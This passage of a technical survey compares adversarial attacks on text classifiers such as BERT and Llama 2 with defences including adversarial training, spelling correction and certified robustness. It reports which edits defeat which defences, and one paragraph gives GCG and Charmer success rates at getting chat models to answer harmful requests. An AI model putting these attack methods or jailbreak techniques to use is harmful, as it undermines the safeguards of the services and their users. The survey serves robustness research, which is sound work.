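| RTE | 72.6% (0.7 s) | 97.0% (2.5 s) |
| SST-2 | 97.5% (1.1 s) | 100% (1.3 s) |

The gradient version was faster on every dataset but succeeded less often. On AG News, it also needed about twice as many edits (7.3 compared with 3.7).

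The cause is probably the weighted average. Any single candidate is an average with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on the others, so the best average has a loss at least as high as the best candidate. But the model may misclassify the average while classifying every sentence in it correctly. Suppose the wrong class trails by 1 point on sentences A and B, leads by 0.5 halfway between them, and leads by 0.2 on sentence C. An optimiser that maximises the lead can settle on the mixture of A and B. The attack then has to submit A or B, and it fails even though C would have worked. Charmer tests each sentence separately, so it would choose C.

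This is only one way to use gradients, and the researchers built it as an alternative to their proposed method. A stronger version might use the gradient to shortlist edits and then test them. Still, the results show that a gradient attack can miss adversarial examples that a search over the same kinds of edits finds.

Charmer's 98.5% is also a white-box result in one sense, because the attack takes thousands of queries. Someone with the parameters can run them in less than ten seconds, but a remote service might not allow that many. A developer who wants to know the worst case should therefore run Charmer as well as the gradient attacks.

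### One attack, three success rates

GBDA's success rate against BERT on AG News was about 97% in Guo and colleagues' own tests, 70.3% in *TextGrad*'s experiments and 42.1% in those of Abad Rocamora and colleagues. Other attacks varied too:

| Attack on BERT, AG News | Original paper | *TextGrad* | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 97% | 70.3% | 42.1% |
| TextFooler | 87% | 59.4% | 79.0% |
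| BERT-Attack | – | 62.4% | 29.9% |
| BAE-R | – | 68.0% | 17.1% |
| TextGrad | 74.5% | 74.5% | 85.9% |

GBDA limits its changes only through penalties, whose weights the user chooses. *TextGrad* used a weight of 50 or 200 for the similarity penalty, depending on the dataset, and chose 200 for AG News because smaller weights produced very poor text. A heavier penalty keeps the text closer to the original but rules out some of the changes that would have fooled the classifier.

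Much of the drop to 42.1% seems to have happened because Abad Rocamora and colleagues' test held GBDA to lighter edits. The altered AG News texts in that test had an average similarity of 0.93 to the originals, compared with 0.82 on the same kind of measure for Guo and colleagues' texts. The later test's results on other datasets fit this explanation. GBDA succeeded on 98.0% of MNLI texts with a similarity of 0.73, but on only 47.2% of QNLI texts with a similarity of 0.93. The pattern isn't conclusive, because changing one word alters the meaning of a short sentence more than that of a long one.

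Other differences were that the BERT models came from separate training runs and that GBDA draws its texts at random. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give GBDA's AG News success rate as 42.1% in one table and 46.7% in another.

Neither 97% nor 42% is therefore GBDA's success rate in general. The lower figure also isn't evidence that gradients are a poor guide, because BAE-R, which doesn't use them, had a success rate 51 points lower in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests than in *TextGrad*'s, while GBDA's was 28 points lower. BAE-R was also ahead of TextFooler by almost 9 points in *TextGrad* but behind it by 62 in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' paper. A ranking that combines success rates from several papers can reflect differences in their test settings more than differences between the attacks.

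### Large language models as targets

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B, a general language model from 2023. They asked it whether a review was positive or negative and compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. All the attacks in this test were query-based. A faster version of Charmer, which tries new characters at only one position per edit, succeeded on 95.5% of SST-2 reviews with an average of 2.6 edits, compared with 85.8% for TextFooler.

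DeepWordBug, which doesn't test its misspellings on the model, had a success rate of 50.8% against Llama 2, down from 81.4% against BERT. Llama 2 may therefore be more robust to ordinary misspellings, but it was still vulnerable to edits chosen for their effect on its output. Running a large model thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so the researchers first masked tokens to find the most important ones, then considered only positions inside those. This reduced the time per review from 3.3 to 1.5 seconds and hardly affected the success rate.

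Neither this experiment nor SEP-Attack's tests on prompted language models included an attack that used the target's own gradients, so they can't show how much the gradients would have added.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues made such a comparison on another task, getting chat models to answer harmful requests that they should refuse. The resulting prompts are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because the model isn't classifying anything. The white-box attack was GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist token replacements and then tests them. On 50 requests, both GCG and Charmer succeeded every time against Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B. Against Llama 2-Chat, GCG succeeded on 86% and Charmer on 94%, a difference of four requests. Charmer took about a third as long as GCG, but it still needed the model's output probabilities. The test is small and the models are old, but the results give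 no sign that gradients had become essential.

### Losing access to the target

Attacks become much less effective when the attacker can't query the target model than when the attacker only lacks its gradients. Abad Rocamora and colleagues took texts that Charmer or TextFooler had altered to fool one model and submitted them to others. On AG News, no combination of attack and models had a success rate above 9.8%. Transfer was easiest on MNLI, where the highest rate was 55.5%. *TextGrad* reports that its examples also lost much of their effect on other models, although they nearly always transferred better than those from the attacks it was compared with.

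Attacks designed for transfer, such as SEP-Attack and GBDA with GPT-2's gradients, do much better, especially if they can make several attempts. Both used substitute models trained on the same task as the target.

The nearest comparison for edits that don't depend on the model is Gao and colleagues' random baseline, which hardly affected an LSTM's accuracy on AG News. That effect is unusually small, since fixed rules such as removing all the spaces have harmed other word-level classifiers far more.

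The table below collects results on AG News, with BERT as the target in every row except the last. The first three rows come from the same experiments, but the others had different settings, so small differences between them mean little.

| Kind of attack | What the target must provide | Cost per text | Success rate | Changes to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, token replacements (TextGrad) | Parameters | 8.0 seconds | 85.9% | 55.4 character edits, similarity 0.77 |
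| White-box, character edits (gradient version of Charmer) | Parameters | 8.2 seconds | 86.9% | 7.3 character edits, similarity 0.87 |
| Query-based, many queries (Charmer) | Scores | 8.7 seconds and thousands of queries | 98.5% | 3.7 character edits, similarity 0.95 |
| Query-based, few queries (TextFooler) | Scores | Up to 100 queries | 18.8% | Words replaced with synonyms |
| Query-based, labels only (LeapAttack) | Labels | Up to 100 queries | 30.4% | Words replaced |
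| Transfer, many attempts (GBDA on GPT-2) | Labels | Up to 1,000 submissions | About 91% | Tokens replaced, with no fixed limit |
| Transfer, few attempts (SEP-Attack) | Labels | Up to 10 submissions | 58.8% | About 15% of words replaced at most |
| Transfer, one attempt (Charmer or TextFooler) | Nothing | One submission | 9.8% at most | Same as in the original attack |
| Model-independent (random misspellings, LSTM) | Nothing | One submission | About 1% | Up to 30 words misspelt |

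## How defences fare against each kind of attack

Hiding a service's scores or limiting queries makes a remote attacker's work harder but doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes, so it barely hinders an attacker who has a copy of the model or a good substitute. Other defences change how the classifier is trained, clean its input, or prove that no edit within a set limit can change the label.

### Adversarial training

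Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and includes them in the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a mixture of two losses:

J̃(θ, x, y) = α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y)), y)

The first term is the loss on the ordinary image, and the second is the loss on its FGSM version with the same label. They set α to 0.5 and recomputed the FGSM images throughout training so that they always matched the network's current weaknesses.

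For the linear classifier with 1,000 features, FGSM lowered an input's score from +2 to −3. Ordinary training has little to correct on the original input, because the classifier already labels it correctly. Adversarial training also includes the loss on the perturbed input, which scores −3. That loss falls only if the classifier relies less on features that an attacker can cancel by shifting each one by 0.1.

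On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of the same size. Error was 86.2% when they added or subtracted ε at random, and 90.4% when they drew the noise evenly from between −ε and +ε. The effects of random noise mostly cancel out, so it rarely makes a training image much harder to classify.

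The adversarially trained network also resisted a transfer attack, misclassifying 19.6% of the images built against an ordinary network. But its average confidence on the images it misclassified was still 81.4%. The 17.9% figure measures only a single-step attack. PGD caused more than twice as many errors as FGSM in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, so a stronger attack would probably have caused more errors in the 2014 network too.

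Ebrahimi and colleagues could do the same for text because HotFlip is fast enough to run during training. For each training text, they computed one gradient and made the highest-ranked swaps all at once, changing 20% of the characters. They compared this with training on random character swaps and with Miyato and colleagues' altered embeddings, adapted to characters. They then attacked each classifier with HotFlip's beam search, using swaps only:

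| Training | Error on unaltered texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character swaps | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Altered embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on randomly changed texts did little, as with images. Training on HotFlip examples helped most and even improved accuracy on unaltered texts. It raised the classifier's accuracy under attack from about 2% to 28%, but the attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of the texts.

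The attack still succeeds because it searches more thoroughly than the version used in training. During training, HotFlip chose all its swaps from a single gradient, ignoring how one swap changes the effect of the next. In the test, it used beam search, recomputing the gradient after each swap and keeping the ten best texts. The classifier had learned to resist swaps that looked effective individually, but not combinations chosen to work together. Training with beam search would fix this mismatch but take far longer. Ebrahimi and colleagues note the same problem in image classifiers, where the strongest attacks are too slow to train on and break models trained on weaker ones.

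### Attacks not used in training

*TextGrad* reports how well adversarial training protects BERT against other attacks. The table gives its accuracy on SST-2 film reviews:

| Trained on | No attack | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Embeddings altered by PGD | 92.3% | 10.2% | 23.7% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
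| TextFooler examples | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| TextGrad examples | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% |

Altering the embeddings barely helped against attackers who have to submit real text. Training on TextFooler examples mainly protected against TextFooler. Training on TextGrad examples protected against a wider range of attacks, including the three query-based ones, but lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered reviews by almost 13 percentage points.

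All four attacks replace words or tokens. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested character edits and found that the protection didn't extend to them. Training BERT on TextGrad examples lowered TextFooler's success rate from 95.2% to 71.4%, while the success rate of a Charmer attack limited to one character edit went from 64.0% to 67.3%. The researchers conclude that the training made character-level robustness worse. The evidence for this is weak, because the 67.3% figure varied by 4.9 points across five training runs, but the training clearly didn't help. Training on Charmer's examples cut Charmer's success rate to 20.3% but left TextFooler's at 95.2%.

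How well a defence works depends more on the kind of edit than on whether the attacker uses gradients. Adversarial training on word replacements helps against both gradient-based and query-based word attacks, but not against misspellings.

### Hiding the gradient without removing the errors

Gradient masking makes a classifier look robust by depriving the attacker of useful gradients. Suppose the 1,000-feature classifier first rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a feature then usually has no effect on the score, so the derivatives are zero and neither FGSM nor PGD can tell which way to change the features. But adversarial examples still exist. Moving every feature by 0.1 in the right direction also moves every rounded feature by 0.1, so the score still falls from +2 to −3.

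The attacker can recover the direction by computing the gradient as if the rounding step left its input unchanged. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) generalises this technique. The attacker runs the defended model forwards unaltered, but replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a similar smooth function when working backwards. The paper also describes how to get around two other ways of obscuring the gradient. If a defence transforms its input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many transformations. If a defence repeats a computation so often that the gradient vanishes or explodes, the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the repetition.

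"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences presented at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on obscured gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Used without other defences, the six classified between 0% and 9% of the altered images correctly, and the seventh 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' method, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack and showed no sign of obscured gradients.

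Athalye and colleagues consider gradient masking likely if a single-step attack beats an iterative one, or if an attack with no limit on perturbation size still fails on some inputs. It is also likely if random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, or if an attack without gradients does better than one with them.

Two results in *TextGrad* illustrate this check on text classifiers. Training BERT with ASCC, which uses weighted blends of word embeddings, cut GBDA's success rate on SST-2 sentences from 85.7% to 27.7%. But the success rate of BBA, which uses no gradients from the target model, rose from 86.0% to 91.7%, so testing with GBDA alone would have made ASCC look far stronger than it was. Similarly, FreeLB, which also trains on altered embeddings, cut HotFlip's success rate from 56.1% to 23.8% but BBA's only to 83.6%.

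TextGrad still succeeded on 92.0% of sentences against ASCC, so the defence does not remove gradients completely. GBDA also optimises blends of embeddings, so ASCC may have blocked only GBDA's way of using the gradient.

When a query-based attack beats a gradient attack on a text classifier, that doesn't prove a defence is masking the gradient. Charmer, a query-based attack, beats gradient attacks even on undefended BERT models, because the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a whole edit to the text. Testing with query-based attacks is still necessary, and developers can easily do it on their own model. A defence tested only against gradient attacks may have made the gradient less useful to attackers without making the model harder to fool.

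### Cleaning the text first

Pruthi and colleagues (2019) proposed a spelling corrector that guesses the intended word for each misspelling and passes the corrected text to the classifier. Jones and colleagues (2020) proposed robust encodings, which sort words and their likely misspellings into clusters and give every member of a cluster the same code. If "film" and "flim" share a code, swapping one for the other can't change the classifier's output. But the classifier also can't distinguish between different words in the same cluster.

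Both defences assumed an attacker who follows five rules:

- never edit the same word twice
- never change the first character of a word
- never change the last character
- leave words of fewer than four characters alone
- use only lowercase English letters

Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked BERT on SST-2 with Charmer, first under all five rules and then with one rule removed at a time. These were its success rates:

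| Rules the attacker follows | Spelling correction | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| All except the rule on short words | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| All except the rule on repeated edits | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| All except the rule on last characters | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| All except the rule on first characters | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| All except the rule on lowercase letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
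| None | 100% | 100% |

Under all five rules, Charmer succeeded on 96.65% of sentences without a defence and 0.96% with robust encodings. The encodings therefore stopped almost every attack of the kind they were built for, but they lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 92.4% to 83.9%. Allowing characters other than lowercase letters was enough to raise Charmer's success rate against the encodings to 98.09%.

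That change lets the attacker insert digits, punctuation and spaces. Spaces are a particular problem because both defences treat any text between two spaces as a word, so they interpret "mus eum" as two words instead of repairing one misspelling. The rules were meant to keep each word readable, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues object that an attacker can make one word unreadable as long as readers still understand the sentence. Spammers already ignore the rules, using spellings such as "vi@gra" that break the last one.

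Character normalisation replaces look-alike characters with standard letters, deletes invisible ones and often converts capitals to lowercase. It changes a Cyrillic "е" to a Latin "e" whether the attacker chose it using gradients, using queries or out of habit. But it can't correct "flim" to "film", because "flim" contains only ordinary letters, and it turns HotFlip's "mooP" into "moop", which is still misspelt. A rule that changed "@" to "a" would turn "vi@gra" back into "viagra" but corrupt every email address.

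### Interval bounds for substitutions

The defences described so far are known to resist only the attacks they were tested against. Certified robustness is a proof that no edit within a given budget changes the classifier's label. The proof holds for every attacker who stays within that budget, whatever they know about the model. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof.

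For word substitutions, the proof can use interval bounds. Suppose the lead of "positive" over "negative" is 2a − b + 0.7, where (a, b) is the embedding of one word in a review. The attacker may replace "good" with "decent" or "fine":

| Word | Embedding | Lead of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | 1.7 |
| decent | (0.6, 1.8) | 0.1 |
| fine | (0.9, 2) | 0.5 |

The method draws the smallest box that contains the words' embeddings, instead of testing each word. Here, a lies between 0.6 and 1, and b between 1 and 2. The lead is lowest at the corner (0.6, 2), where it is 2 × 0.6 − 2 + 0.7 = −0.1. The method therefore can't certify the review, even though none of the three words lies at that corner and all of them keep the label.

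In a deep network, the same calculation turns bounds on each layer's input into bounds on its output, up to the class scores. It covers all combinations of substitutions at once, with only one box per word. However, the boxes usually become too loose to prove anything unless the network was trained to keep them tight.

Jia and colleagues (2019) used interval bounds to prove robustness to synonym swaps, and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) used them for letters replaced by a neighbouring key. Both methods depend on a short list of substitutes for each word or letter. If any character could appear anywhere, the bounds at each position would have to cover the whole alphabet, and the proof would have to hold for every text of that length. Insertions and deletions are a further problem because they change the length, so the bounds no longer line up with the text.

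### Certificates for edit distance

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, limit how fast the scores can change instead of using boxes. If one character edit can reduce the correct class's lead by at most G, a text with a lead of g is safe against g/G edits, rounded down. Their method, LipsLev, bounds how much each layer can magnify a change and multiplies these bounds to get G. During training, it divides each layer's output by its bound, which keeps G at or below 1. With a lead of 2.3, no two insertions, deletions or replacements can then change the label.

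The tests used character-level convolutional networks. For each dataset, the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. The "actual" column comes from trying every possible single edit. Trying every combination of two edits was too slow.

| Dataset | No attack | Actual, one edit | Certified, one edit | Under Charmer, two edits | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
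| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

On AG News, many texts are safe against one edit but have no certificate, because LipsLev's bound is conservative. With two edits, the true accuracy is between the 13.9% certified with LipsLev and the 46.5% left after the Charmer attack. LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for trying every possible one-edit change.

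The guarantee has other drawbacks. With ordinary training, the same kind of network reached 86% to 89% accuracy on SST-2, but the method could certify none of its answers. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues penalised G heavily instead of fixing it, one network gave nearly every sentence the same label. Its certified accuracy was 55.7%, far above that of any useful model in the SST-2 table, and its ordinary accuracy was 56.2%. A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust, so certified accuracy is informative only alongside ordinary accuracy.

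*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed this way, describes this work as a first step in bringing such certificates to text. The work does not yet extend to transformers, partly because a single character edit can change how a tokeniser splits the text, and partly because no fixed G exists for a standard transformer. *WARP* (2026) gives a certificate for transformers, but the certificate bounds changes to a vector inside the network, so it doesn't establish how many words or letters an attacker may change.

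Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, get around these obstacles by treating the classifier as a sealed box and taking a vote:

1. Make many copies of the text, deleting each word in each copy with probability p.
2. Classify all the copies and choose the label with the most votes.
3. Calculate how many word edits could not have changed the winner.

The third step relies on the fact that an edit can affect only the copies in which an edited word survives. If the attacker edits r words, all of them disappear from a share pʳ of the copies, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than 1 − pʳ. The winner is safe as long as its lead is at least twice that. If μ₁ is a lower bound on the winner's share and μ₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the certified number of edits is

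r = log_p(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2), rounded down

With p = 0.9 and vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the formula gives 5.67, so no combination of up to five word insertions, deletions or replacements can change the label. Even with a unanimous vote, the guarantee covers only six such edits.

The base classifier was RoBERTa, retrained on texts with deleted words:

| Dataset | Average words | Words deleted | Ordinary RoBERTa | CERT-ED | Median certified edits |
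|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

At least half of the spam dataset's messages therefore got the highest certificate possible at that deletion rate. Evidence of spam seems to be spread so widely through a message that about 23 remaining words out of 228 are enough to classify it. A film review's verdict may depend on one "not", and the method lost more accuracy on the IMDB reviews than on any other dataset. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence and requires classifying 4,000 copies of the text, plus 1,000 to choose the label.

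A deletion rate of 90% leaves about four words of an average AG News text and 38 of a SatNews article, so one rate can't suit both. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the rate depend on text length and proves that the vote still gives a valid certificate. On four language tasks, it reports little or no loss of ordinary accuracy and a median certified region that contains up to 10³⁰ times as many texts as before. In CERT-ED's results on SatNews, eight edits corresponded to about 10⁵⁵ texts, or nearly seven orders of magnitude per edit, so a factor of 10³⁰ amounts to only four or five more edited words. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses CERT-ED's bound to build a substitute that needs less computation but may approve a text that isn't safe.

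Most attacks on long texts change more words than these certificates cover. TextFooler replaced about 6% of the words in IMDB reviews, or 13 words in an average review, while the median certificate for those reviews covers two. A universal trigger of three words counts as three insertions, which is within the median for spam but not for AG News. Crude methods exceed the limit by the widest margin. Lowd and Meek's spammer who made no queries added more than 100 words, and removing the spaces from a message edits nearly every word in it. A classifier may still label such texts correctly, but no certificate guarantees that it will.
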